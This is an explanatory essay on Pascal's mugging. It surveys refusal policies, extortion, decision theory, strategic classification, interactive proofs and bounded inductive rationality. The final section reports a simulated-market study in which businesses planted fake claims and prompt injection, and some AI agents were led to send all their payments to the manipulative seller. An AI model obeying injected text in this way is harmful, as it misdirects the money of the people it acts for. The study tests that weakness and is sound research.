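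Hiller and Hasan's cautious reply to Balfour's mugger works only where the tiny risks to humanity are symmetrical, and they think at least some of them are. The two shops may be such a case. A stranger's claim about a particular brewery is harder to match with an opposite risk, because nobody has told Pascal about a plague he could stop by *not* buying the beer.

*Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging* raises a different worry, that imagined payoffs could also count against sensible bets. Suppose a friend gives a woman a lottery ticket with a one-in-ten-million chance of winning $50 million, which makes it worth $5 on average. Perhaps we live in a simulation whose makers hate gambling and will punish anyone who keeps the ticket. She may not be 99.99999% sure that this is false. Simulators who love gambling are also possible, but the paper suggests they are less likely, since so many religions disapprove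 of it. If she uses a remote possibility to offset the mugger's promise, she needs a reason not to do the same with her ticket.

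## Refusal as a standing policy

Muggers choose whom to approach, and they prefer people who pay. How an agent answers offers therefore affects how many she receives and how many of those are honest. This is a reason to choose a standing policy, a rule for answering all offers of a given kind, before any arrive.

The blog post *Reply To (Eliezer Yudkowsky): Pascal’s Muggle Infinitesimal Priors and Strong Evidence* argues that paying strangers who claim to be Matrix Lords would encourage more strangers to claim it. It compares this to robbery. Robbers carry guns because people hand over their wallets at gunpoint, and if people also handed them over to anyone pointing a banana, robbers would carry bananas.

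### What a reputation for paying costs

Suppose an agent gets 101 offers a year, each with a stake of $5. One is genuine and would bring her a net gain of *B*. The other 100 are false, and she can't tell which is which. If she pays them all, she loses $500 on the false ones, so paying is worthwhile only if *B* is more than $500. Then scammers learn that she pays, and they send her 10,000 false offers a year, while she still gets only one genuine one. If she pays them all now, she loses $50,000 on the false ones, so *B* has to be more than $50,000 for paying to be worthwhile.

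| Net gain from the genuine offer | Yearly result if nobody knows she pays | Yearly result once everybody knows |
|---|---|---|
| $400 | −$100 | −$49,600 |
| $20,000 | $19,500 | −$30,000 |
| $1 million | $999,500 | $950,000 |

Her reputation changes the right answer only if *B* is between $500 and $50,000. In that range, she would be wrong to rely on the odds she observed while refusing, because paying changes them from 1 in 101 to 1 in 10,001.

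The figure of 10,000 is made up, and the true one could be much higher. If approaching her costs a scammer 10 cents and she always pays $5, every approach earns him $4.90, so scammers will keep coming until she runs out of money. Approaching her is profitable only if she pays more than 2% of offers, so she could pay just under 2%, chosen at random, without attracting anyone new. If *B* is $20,000, she would gain about $400 a year on average from the genuine offer and lose about $10 on the original 100 false ones. That is much less than $19,500 but better than refusing everything.

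A commenter on the banana post suggested a different compromise, paying until one has met too many muggers. This limits the loss, but scammers would compete for whatever she was willing to lose. If she set aside $500 a year, about 5,000 of them could approach her before their combined costs reached $500. If she then paid 100 offers at random, she would have only a 2% chance of including the genuine one. With *B* at $20,000, she would spend $500 for an expected gain of $400.

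She would do better to pay only when the offerer gives proof that would cost more than $5 to fake. Liars would then gain nothing by learning her policy, but an honest offerer who can supply such proof cheaply would still have a reason to approach her.

Her policy can also cover the numbers in an offer. The banana post recommends treating 3↑↑↑3 and 3↑↑↑↑3 alike if the only basis for either is that somebody said it. But if she can check the calculation, she should care much more about saving 20,000 birds than 2,000. The post adds that people can fool themselves in the same way. Someone who gets more excited about a project whenever her estimate grows has a motive to write down larger exponents.

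### Exploitation by repetition

The reputation argument is different from the complaint that anyone who pays once will have to keep paying, which applies even if nobody else hears about the first payment. If a large enough promise justifies her paying the man $5, he can come back tomorrow with a larger promise and ask for $10, and later for her house.

In *No, I won't go there, it feels like you're trying to Pascal-mug me*, Rupert (2018) suggests that paying seems unreasonable because of this vulnerability. He recalls a Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop where one person said that infinitely valuable outcomes deserve attention, and another objected that this was "very Goodhartable", meaning roughly that people could game it. Rupert thinks an agent should be wary of reasoning that would leave her open to exploitation, even if she has no reason to expect anyone to exploit her.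 He suggests that she think longer before acting on such reasoning. Extra thought may reveal a mistake in the mugger's argument, but if it doesn't, the calculation still favors paying.

If a mugger can exploit someone in this way until she has given him her savings, that doesn't prove that her preferences are inconsistent. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss, and she hasn't quite accepted one, because she thinks each payment bought a small chance of an enormous reward. She knew when she paid that she would almost certainly end up poor.

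Running out of money gives her one reason to refuse that holds by her own standards. Suppose she has $5 left and thinks there is a 10⁻²⁰ chance that the man in front of her is genuine, and a 10⁻¹⁸ chance that she will later meet a genuine mugger who proves his powers and asks for the same $5. If both would deliver the same reward, keeping the money is worth 100 times as much as paying now, however large the reward is. But the first man can respond by promising 1,000 times as much. The reason also wouldn't apply if she had $10, because she could pay him and still keep $5 for later.

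### Threats and promises

Paying can also reward extortion, but only if the mugger makes a threat. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example. Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice can press a button that would wipe out Bob's savings but cost her $500. She says she will press it unless he pays her $1,000.

If Bob considers only this threat, he should pay if he thinks the chance of her pressing the button is above 10%. But Alice first has to decide whether to threaten him. Suppose she has bound herself to press the button if he refuses. She then gains $1,000 if he pays and loses $500 if he doesn't, so threatening him is worthwhile only if the chance that he will pay is above one in three. If everyone knows that Bob refuses, she has no reason to threaten him, and he keeps his $10,000.

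*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes a case with higher stakes. A researcher has the source code of a share-trading AI and can use it to predict the AI's actions perfectly. The researcher could release a virus that would cost the researcher and the AI at least $150 million each unless the AI paid $100 million within a day. Once the virus is out, the AI loses less by paying. But the researcher releases it only after concluding that the AI will pay, so an AI that would refuse never faces the demand.

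Refusing can be the better policy even if the prediction is unreliable. If the researcher is wrong 10% of the time, an AI that refuses loses $15 million on average, while one that pays loses $90 million. Refusing is better as long as the researcher is wrong less than 40% of the time.

With promises, a reputation for refusing has a cost.

| | She is known to refuse | She is known to pay |
|---|---|---|
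| Someone who would carry out a threat | Has no reason to threaten her | Threatens her and takes the stake |
| A liar | Has no reason to approach her | Takes the stake |
| Someone who would keep a promise | Takes his offer elsewhere | Makes the offer, and she gains *B* |

She loses nothing if her refusals stop threats, but she loses *B* each time they deter an honest offer. Some people overlook this difference between threats and promises when they argue that Pascal's mugging is solved because it is blackmail and a well-chosen strategy never pays blackmailers. Their argument might apply to the stranger of 2007, who threatened to kill people, but Bostrom's mugger admitted he had forgotten his gun and then only promised happy days.

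It can also be hard to tell a threat from an ordinary price. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) considers an AI that changes its own goals so that it will never want to pay blackmailers. If blackmailers believed this, they would probably leave it alone. But a barista also withholds a latte until the customer pays, and the AI might still want to bribe some of its enemies to become allies. A rule against paying blackmailers would have to permit ordinary purchases and bribes of this kind.

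One way to tell extortion from trade is to ask whether the agent would be better off if everyone knew she never paid. Suppose her neighbour plays loud music and wants $10 to turn it down. If he plays it because he likes it, a reputation for refusing will leave her with the noise, so paying him is a trade. If he plays it to make people pay him, he will stop once he learns that she won't, so his demand is extortion. She may not know his motive, and he has an incentive to claim that he likes the music even if he doesn't.

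### The wager as extortion

Stuart Armstrong applies this distinction to Pascal's original wager in *[Stub] Extortion and Pascal’s wager*. People usually present the wager's premises, that there may be a God and that unbelievers may suffer after death, as facts about the universe. Armstrong points out that a God who arranges this suffering to make people believe is practising extortion. He assumes that such a God would follow timeless decision theory, on which an agent takes into account how others would respond to its way of deciding. If so, he argues, people should reject the deal even if they are sure that God exists. They should still respond to a god who offers heaven instead of threatening hell.

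One commenter argued that hell might be a fact about the universe and not a threat, in which case refusing to be intimidated wouldn't make it go away. The same commenter added that nearly all revealed religions say God is good, so someone who assumes an extortionate God is assessing a different religion. Another couldn't see why calling the threat extortion meant that one should reject it. Someone also asked how the attempt to separate extortion from trade was going and was told that it had still got nowhere.

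Armstrong's rule works only if God decided whether to create hell by predicting how people would respond to it. If hell exists whatever they do, ignoring the threat might send them there. The rule also doesn't answer the standard version of the wager, because the infinite value of heaven is enough on its own to make believing the better bet. A person who ignored threats of hell but accepted offers of heaven would still wager for God.

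### When one honest mugger outweighs everything

The reputation model limited *B*. Without that limit, if the mugger promises 3↑↑↑3 lives and the agent values each life equally, the expected gain from paying exceeds any plausible loss to liars. Losing $50,000 a year for fifty years would cost her $2.5 million, enough to save 500 lives elsewhere at $5,000 each. Even if her chance of ever meeting an honest mugger is only 10⁻¹⁰⁰, her expected gain from a promise of 3↑↑↑3 lives is far above 500 lives.

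A commenter on the banana post made this objection and said that it holds unless the agent adopts a leverage penalty. Choosing a policy instead of a single action doesn't help, because de Blanc's result about diverging expected utilities covers policies too. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) defends a theory on which agents act as they would have committed to act in advance, but it assumes that utility is limited enough for every expected utility to be finite, so it doesn't settle this case.

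The banana post offers several replies. Its preferred one is that paying could also do enormous harm in other worlds. People there face similar muggers and may reason as the agent does, so her decision is in effect also theirs. If the ancestors of the Matrix Lords had spent their days cheating each other with stories about Matrix Lords, they might never have built the Matrix. This reply puts very large numbers on both sides, but it doesn't show that the harm from paying is larger than the benefit. To show that, the agent would have to compare two speculative chains of events with impossible precision.

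Another reply is that a person should choose a policy before meeting any muggers, when offers without evidence seem an insignificant source of good. Hearing someone make the claim then raises its probability enormously, but she keeps to her policy until she sees evidence like a hole in the sky. The writer admits that this is inconsistent but defends it as Yudkowsky does, by appealing to limited computing power. The policy may be good practical advice, but it works only because she originally gave honest muggers an extremely low probability. The writer also suggests that the total good people can expect to do by paying muggers is at most about one life per person. This limit amounts to a leverage penalty, so the policy alone hasn't answered the objection.

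Threats are less vulnerable to this objection, because paying and refusing can both put the same number of lives at risk. Suppose real Matrix Lords can threaten to kill *N* people, but make the threat only if they expect the agent to pay. If she is known to pay, they all threaten her, and 1% kill the people anyway after taking her money. If she is known to refuse, 0.1% of them misjudge her, make the threat and carry it out. Refusing then leads to a tenth as many expected deaths, however large a number the mugger names.

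However, some Matrix Lords might make threats without caring whether she is likely to pay. If one in twenty did this and killed only when she refused, refusing would lead to about five times as many expected deaths as paying. Nobody knows how Matrix Lords choose their victims, so deterrence can justify refusing even an unlimited threat only if the agent makes assumptions about the mugger that she can't check.

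### Offers nobody else will hear about

The reputation argument also seems to fail if nobody finds out that the agent paid. Another commenter on the banana post doubted that paying would attract even one more mugger. He wrote that even if he published an essay saying he would pay, probably no reader would both want to cheat him out of $5 and be able to reach him for less than $5.

That sounds right for a conversation in an alley, but email costs almost nothing to send. Real fraudsters also seek out people who have paid before, as in the "fraud funds recovery" scams that Herley mentions. Someone deciding whether to answer an inheritance email should therefore assume that a payment will bring more emails.

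For a truly secret offer, defenders of refusal can appeal to prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares give an example in which a woman hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1 million. An honest and accurate predictor learns whether the rumour is true and sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if she either has no termites and will pay, or has termites and won't pay.

Paying doesn't affect whether the house has termites, though it may look sensible when the letter arrives, because everyone who pays turns out to have none. If the chance of an infestation is 1%, a woman who would pay gets the letter 99% of the time and loses $990 on average. A woman who would refuse gets it only when she has termites, and loses nothing by refusing. Both face the same 1% chance of damage. So a tendency to pay can be expensive from the first letter, even if nobody sees the payment.

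A mugger in an alley can't predict people nearly this well. He may know that people of a certain kind tend to pay, but a single secret payment won't change what he knows. To count that payment as doing harm beyond the lost money, the agent has to treat her choice as settling what everyone who reasons like her will do. Causal decision theory rules this out because it judges an action only by what it causes.

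The dispute between functional and causal decision theory is still open. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a philosophy journal referee's published report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, explains why academic philosophers were slow to accept the theory and why the referee thought it was wrong. Much of the case for a standing policy doesn't depend on who is right, since even a causal decision theorist would bind herself in advance to refuse if she expected this to reduce future threats. The two sides disagree about what she should do if she failed to bind herself and the mugger is already in front of her. Under causal decision theory, if she is certain that her answer won't affect any later offer, she should ignore reputation and consider only what paying this mugger would cause.

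### Muggers and hurricanes

Other critics think that focusing on reputation replaces a hard problem with an easy one. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky worried about an AI whose actions would depend on tiny differences between tiny probabilities, and that can happen without a mugger. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* therefore says at the outset that it isn't about someone who shows up to threaten you.

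A hurricane illustrates the critics' point. Suppose a storm destroys low-lying houses once every twenty years on average. The owner of a $200,000 house should expect to lose an average of $10,000 a year, so full insurance for $4,000 a year is a bargain. She can't avoid the gamble by announcing that she never takes strange bets, because going without insurance is also a bet. A reputation for refusing such bets also won't make hurricanes less common.

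Defenders of refusal answer that a person who wants the agent's money, unlike a storm, can study how she makes decisions and design an offer to exploit any mistake in her reasoning. If she knows that she reasons badly about small probabilities, she has good reason to avoid complicated bets with strangers while still buying insurance. The insurer also gains from being believed, but she can look up how often hurricanes happen instead of relying on his word.

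This answer justifies treating muggers and storms differently, but it doesn't settle how she should treat tiny chances of enormous harm that nobody invented. Balfour's mugger uses both kinds of claim. His story about the brewery rests only on his word, so a policy of ignoring strangers' stories would cover it. But his estimate of how many people could live in the future comes from published research, and would be just as relevant if he had never entered the pub. Even if Pascal never buys pints for strangers, he still has to decide whether that estimate should affect his other choices, such as which shop to walk to.

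## What a more capable agent could evaluate, and what it could not

Refusing strangers' offers is a good policy for an agent who can't tell honest strangers from liars. If she could tell them apart, the same policy would make her miss genuine offers while protecting her from very little. Readers of *Pascal's Muggle* argued in 2013 about how much an agent could gain from better judgement.

One reader recalled a television programme in which a man dressed as a tramp walked down the street offering people $20, and everyone ignored him. The reader accepted that someone who can't evaluate an offer, or doesn't want to make the effort, is safest refusing anything that resembles a scam. But the reader thought it worth asking how a clever, attentive agent might accept the rare good offers without paying con artists.

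Another participant asked whether a clever enough scammer could fool that agent too. The first reader answered that this depends on what the scammer controls. If he can surround her with a simulated world or alter her mind directly, he can make her believe anything. Otherwise, if she reasons reliably and has access to real evidence, she becomes harder to deceive about whatever that evidence concerns as she gets better at weighing it, even if the scammer is far cleverer than she is.

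This seems right when the evidence is out of the scammer's reach. Suppose a stranger offers to sell her a $300,000 house for $100,000 and wants a $1,000 deposit today. She looks up the owner at the land registry. A brilliant liar can tell a better story than a stupid one, but the register will show somebody else's name in either case, unless he is clever enough to get into the registry's files and change it.

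The opponent still thought that a scammer who knew how the more capable agent reaches her conclusions could exploit her method, which would put the two of them in an arms race. In the opponent's view, her better judgement would still be pattern-matching on surface features, though more complicated. The first reader conceded that the opponent's conclusion would follow if this guess about her method was right.

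A share-tip fraud supports the opponent. Suppose the scammer knows that she trusts people with good track records. He emails 1,024 people about a share, telling half that it will rise this week and half that it will fall. The next week he sends new predictions to only the 512 who got the correct one, and he keeps halving the list this way. After ten weeks, one person has received ten correct predictions. If she is that person, all the evidence she has seen is real, but she doesn't know how many other people he wrote to.

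She could ask for ten more predictions before paying, and he would have one chance in 1,024 of getting them all right. If he expected her to ask, he could start with 1,048,576 people and still have one left after twenty weeks. But each extra week takes only a little patience from her, while it doubles the number of people he has to start with. To have someone left after 33 weeks, he would need more people than there are on Earth.

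### When the liar knows the rule

Computer scientists study the opponent's worry as strategic classification. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) begin *Strategic Classification* with the finding that pupils do better at school when their parents own more books. If a school chose pupils by the number of books at home, parents could buy books that nobody reads.

The model is a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. The Contestant reads the rule and may then change what the Jury sees, at a cost they both know. He scores 1 if the Jury accepts him and −1 if she rejects him, so he gains 2 by turning a rejection into an acceptance and will fake whatever he needs if faking it costs less than that. The Jury wants her verdicts to match what people were like before they changed anything.

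A rule can work even when everyone knows it. Suppose the school wants pupils from homes with more than 100 books, books cost $5 each, and a place is worth $1,000 to every family. If the school accepts anyone with more than 100 books, even a family with none can get in by spending $505, so everyone gets in. If it requires 300 books, a family with 100 would have to spend $1,000, the full value of the place, and so has nothing to gain. A family with 101 spends $995 and gets in. The school admits exactly the families it wanted, although those that started with 101 to 299 books have to buy more.

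Hardt and colleagues prove that a raised cut-off like this works for a broad class of costs. In the simplest case, every profile *x* has a price *g*(*x*), and changing from *x* to *y* costs

max(0, *g*(*y*) − *g*(*x*)).

The Jury can then do as well as any rule allows by setting a single cut-off on how hard a person's features are to acquire. Given enough examples, a fast algorithm finds a cut-off nearly as good as the best one. The rule doesn't use features that people can change effortlessly.

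A liar can easily produce a sincere tone, good spelling and a promise of any size. As in Spence's model of education, a cut-off works only if liars find it harder to reach than honest people do. The agent has one advantage, which is that a liar who passes her test gains only the stake. A larger promise therefore doesn't justify spending more on the fake unless it also persuades her to hand over more.

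Hardt and colleagues tried their method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Half were spam. They estimated roughly how hard it would be for a spammer to change each of 15 features. A spammer can easily make a message longer or shorter, but the message fails its purpose if he leaves out his web address or phone number. They then calculated how spammers would respond to each rule. Their rule beat a standard classifier even when spammers adapted only a little and some of the estimates were wrong. Because the spammers' responses were calculated, the test can't show whether real spammers would find an easy trick that nobody had thought of.

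They also warn against relying on a secret rule, because it may leak and because outsiders can often work it out by watching whom it accepts.

The opponent's case is stronger when the costs of imitation are irregular, so that different liars can easily imitate different honest people. If the Jury accepts a profile, she also accepts everyone who can easily copy it, and the groups of possible imitators overlap. Hardt and colleagues prove that finding a nearly optimal rule is then NP-hard, which means that a fast general method for it would also solve a large family of problems that have no known fast method. In their proof, copying a profile has a cost of either 1.5, which is worthwhile for a gain of 2, or 2.5, which isn't. Choosing which profiles to accept is then as hard as finding a way to satisfy a long list of logical conditions at once.

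The Jury might settle for a rule that no small change would improve. According to *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026), no fast general method can find even one such rule unless the problem classes P and PLS are the same, which computer scientists doubt. Both results are about the hardest cases. An agent may still find a decent rule for the offers she gets, but extra computing power doesn't guarantee she will find the best one.

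### Questions that a liar can't prepare for

Interactive proofs, from another branch of computer science, count more directly against the opponent. In an interactive proof, a checker with modest computing power questions a prover who can calculate anything but may be lying. He can convince her of a true claim by answering honestly, but he can convince her of a false one only by luck, even if he knows exactly how she chooses her questions.

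The lecture notes *permanent and interactive proofs* give an example with graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if rearranging the points of one can make it identical to the other. A ring of four points, for instance, isn't isomorphic to a triangle with a fourth point attached to one corner, though each has four lines. With thousands of points, the difference can be very hard to spot.

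Suppose a stranger claims that two large graphs are not isomorphic. The checker tests him like this:

1. She secretly flips a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. She shuffles its points at random and sends him the result.
3. He has to say which graph she started with.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, the shuffled copy matches only one of them, and with enough computing power he can always find out which. If they are isomorphic, the copy could equally well have come from either, so it contains no information about the coin, and no amount of computing power will help him. He can only guess, so he passes one round with probability 1/2 and 20 rounds with probability 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million.

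An agent who paid $5 to everyone who passed 20 rounds would lose an average of about 0.0005 cents to each liar who tried. She wouldn't turn away any honest provers, because they always pass. This works even if the liar knows her whole method, except for coin flips she hasn't made yet. She doesn't need to keep the flips secret once she has made them, because Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser showed in 1986 that one can redesign any such proof, with two extra rounds, so that the prover sees each flip immediately.

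Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that this kind of questioning works for any claim that a computer could settle with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the calculation would take longer than the age of the universe. A checker can verify still more by questioning two provers separately, as police do with suspects. The provers may agree on a story beforehand, but they can't communicate once the questioning starts.

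Proofs like these can help someone sell a secret. Suppose a man wants $10,000 for the rearrangement that turns one large graph into another. If he shows it to the buyer before she pays, she no longer has to pay him. So he shuffles one of the graphs and sends her the result. She flips a coin to pick one of the two original graphs and asks him to show how the shuffled copy matches it. If he knows the rearrangement, he can do this for either graph, but if he doesn't, he can prepare for only one. Neither answer alone tells her how the two original graphs match. If he answers correctly in 20 rounds, with a fresh shuffle each time, she can be almost certain that he knows the rearrangement.

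But she can't be certain that he will hand it over once she has paid. The proof settled a mathematical claim about two graphs in front of her, and his honesty isn't a mathematical matter. An escrow company could hold her money until the rearrangement arrives, since anyone can check it. But she would have no way to confirm that a Matrix Lord had saved people in another universe, even if he used interactive proofs to show that he has more computing power than every machine on Earth combined.

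The checker must also be able to trust her own mind and equipment. If the liar can see her coin flips in advance, or change her memory of his answers, he will pass every time. Suppose she thinks there is one chance in a billion that he can. His chance of passing 30 rounds by luck is also about one in a billion, so further rounds would hardly make her safer. The reader who defended better judgement in 2013 had already made an exception for deceivers with this kind of control.

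So the opponent was wrong to think that knowing an agent's method is always enough to exploit it. But people rarely make offers that depend only on a mathematical claim, and for the rest the agent has to find another way to learn whom to trust.

### Learning from broken promises

She could try offers and see what happens. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) turns this idea into an exact standard for agents with limited computing power. Standard decision theory assumes that an agent knows every mathematical fact. If she must choose between a payoff of 0.6 and a payoff equal to the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1, the theory's only guidance is to calculate the digit, and she can't. The paper's agent faces many such bets and learns that digits she can't predict are worth 0.5 on average, so she takes the 0.6.

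In their model, an agent makes a series of decisions and gets a reward between 0 and 1 for each. She has a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward for choosing it. She must meet two conditions to count as rational.

- In the long run, her own estimates of her rewards must not be too high on average.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than she expects to get, she must keep testing it. She may go on rejecting it only if its total shortfall in those tests, meaning promised rewards minus actual ones, grows without limit.

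Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent by holding an auction before each decision. Each hypothesis has a budget and bids the reward it predicts, or its whole budget if that is smaller. The agent follows the hypothesis with the highest bid, subtracts the bid from its budget and adds the reward she gets. A hypothesis that bids 0.9 and leads to a reward of 0.2 therefore loses 0.7. Each hypothesis also gets a regular allowance, so it can always bid its way back eventually, but the total allowance per round shrinks towards zero.

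Suppose refusing a mugger is always worth 0.5 and paying him is always worth 0. As long as the hypothesis that she should refuse has enough to bid 0.5, the hypothesis that she should pay must bid more than 0.5 to win, and it loses the whole bid each time it wins. If its allowance is 1 in the first round, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third and so on, it receives about 14.4 in a million rounds, so she pays the mugger at most 28 times in a million offers. If a larger promise led the hypothesis to bid more, it would use up its allowance faster.

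Under this system, a fraudster gains little by paying out small profits first. The hypothesis that he is honest builds up savings only when he delivers more than it predicted, and its later shortfalls can't exceed those savings plus its allowance. The agent also doesn't refuse everything for ever. She would occasionally accept $20 from a man dressed as a tramp, and she would accept regularly once a few of the banknotes had turned out to be real.

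The theory even covers an offerer who knows the agent's program. Suppose that in each round the agent can take 0.5 for certain or open a box. The box contains 1 if her program makes her take the 0.5, and nothing if it makes her open the box. An agent who could work out that she was going to take the 0.5 would know the box was full and open it, contradicting her prediction. The agent in this theory avoids the contradiction by learning from results. The box is empty every time she opens it, so the share of rounds in which she opens it shrinks toward zero.

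Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if one option always yields at least a certain amount, and an agent can quickly identify that option, her long-run average reward will be at least that amount. They describe this as immunity to schemes for extracting money. An offerer who knows everything about her method can still cheat her occasionally, but he can't keep her average below what she could have had by walking away.

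These guarantees hold only in the long run, so they don't help her decide how to answer the first offer. A mugger who asks once for everything she owns could ruin her before she learned anything. The theory also excludes unlimited promises, because it assumes that no reward exceeds 1.

She also has to see whether the promised reward arrives, or her records will reflect only her own assumption about what happened. If a mugger promises to save people in another universe and she records the unseen reward as zero, she will learn to refuse honest Matrix Lords along with the liars. If she records it as delivered, she will never learn to stop paying.

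### When every argument sounds convincing

An agent who can't test an offer in any of these ways has good reason to be stubborn. The blogger Scott Alexander (2019) defends such stubbornness in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay he first posted in 2013. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's pseudohistory *Ages in Chaos* and thought it was obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, and they seemed obviously correct too, as did the rebuttals to the rebuttals.

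He got out of this by reading other crackpots. They all seemed to have overwhelming evidence, but their theories contradicted each other. Noah's Flood couldn't be a memory both of the fall of Atlantis and of a change in the Earth's orbit. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to believe the professors.

Alexander argues that this behavior follows from probability theory. If false arguments convince him as often as true ones, the likelihood ratio is 1, and finding an argument convincing should not change his opinion. A historian who finds true arguments convincing far more often than false ones should take a convincing argument seriously, so a book can be good evidence for her even when it is no evidence for him.

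He thinks most people are in his position on most subjects. A politician, a dishonest businessman or a smooth-talking lover could argue them into anything, so they protect themselves by refusing to believe anything that sounds weird. One of his examples is Pascal's mugging. He has never heard a coherent argument against it, but he has never met anyone who fully accepts it and lives accordingly.

Yudkowsky reacted similarly in 2007, when he preferred to doubt his own grasp of rationality rather than hand over five dollars. This defence doesn't depend on the mugger's honesty, but it doesn't refute the mugger's argument, and anyone confident that expected value is the right standard can't use it.

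But stubborn people keep whatever mistakes they start with. Alexander points out that in some circles it sounds weird to say astrology doesn't work, so a rule against weird beliefs would protect astrology there. He thinks people who take arguments seriously are more likely to become terrorists or believe in quack medicine, but also that only they can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong. They can then make the idea familiar enough for everyone else to consider it.

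A weak evaluator can sometimes rely on the judgement of a stronger one. Alexander once heard someone complain that doctors ignore exciting new studies and then, almost immediately, that between 50% and 90% of medical studies are wrong. Doctors who wait for repeated trials, and for institutes to review the results, avoid most of the bad studies without judging each one themselves. When a new treatment does work, however, their patients get it later. Someone who receives a strange offer can likewise consult a bank or lawyer she chooses herself.

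### AI agents in a simulated market

The 2013 discussion started with a participant's suggestion that an AI could simply learn what is a trick and what isn't. The participant imagined a bad AI trying to manipulate the decisions of a good one. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) have since tested something similar with ordinary purchases. For *Magentic Marketplace*, they built a simulated market in which AI agents ordered for imaginary customers from other AI agents representing restaurants and contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

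Some businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions, such as fake awards, thousands of invented happy customers, or warnings that other restaurants would give people food poisoning. They also tried prompt injection, which is text that an AI may mistake for instructions it has to follow. Prompt injection is a modest, real version of the deceiver who can alter an agent's mind.

Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 was virtually unaffected by any of these tactics. OpenAI's GPT-4o and two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were much more vulnerable, and prompt injection often made them send all their payments to the manipulative business. So an AI can learn to resist familiar tricks, though this ability varies widely between models.

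A business could also exploit all the models without lying, just by replying quickly. The models chose the first proposal they received between 60% and 100% of the time, and rarely chose the third. In some conditions, even Sonnet 4.5 took the first proposal every time.

The experiment doesn't settle the 2013 argument. The businesses didn't study the agents and adapt their tactics, which the opponent expected a scammer to do. They also sold meals and building work, not tiny chances of an enormous reward.
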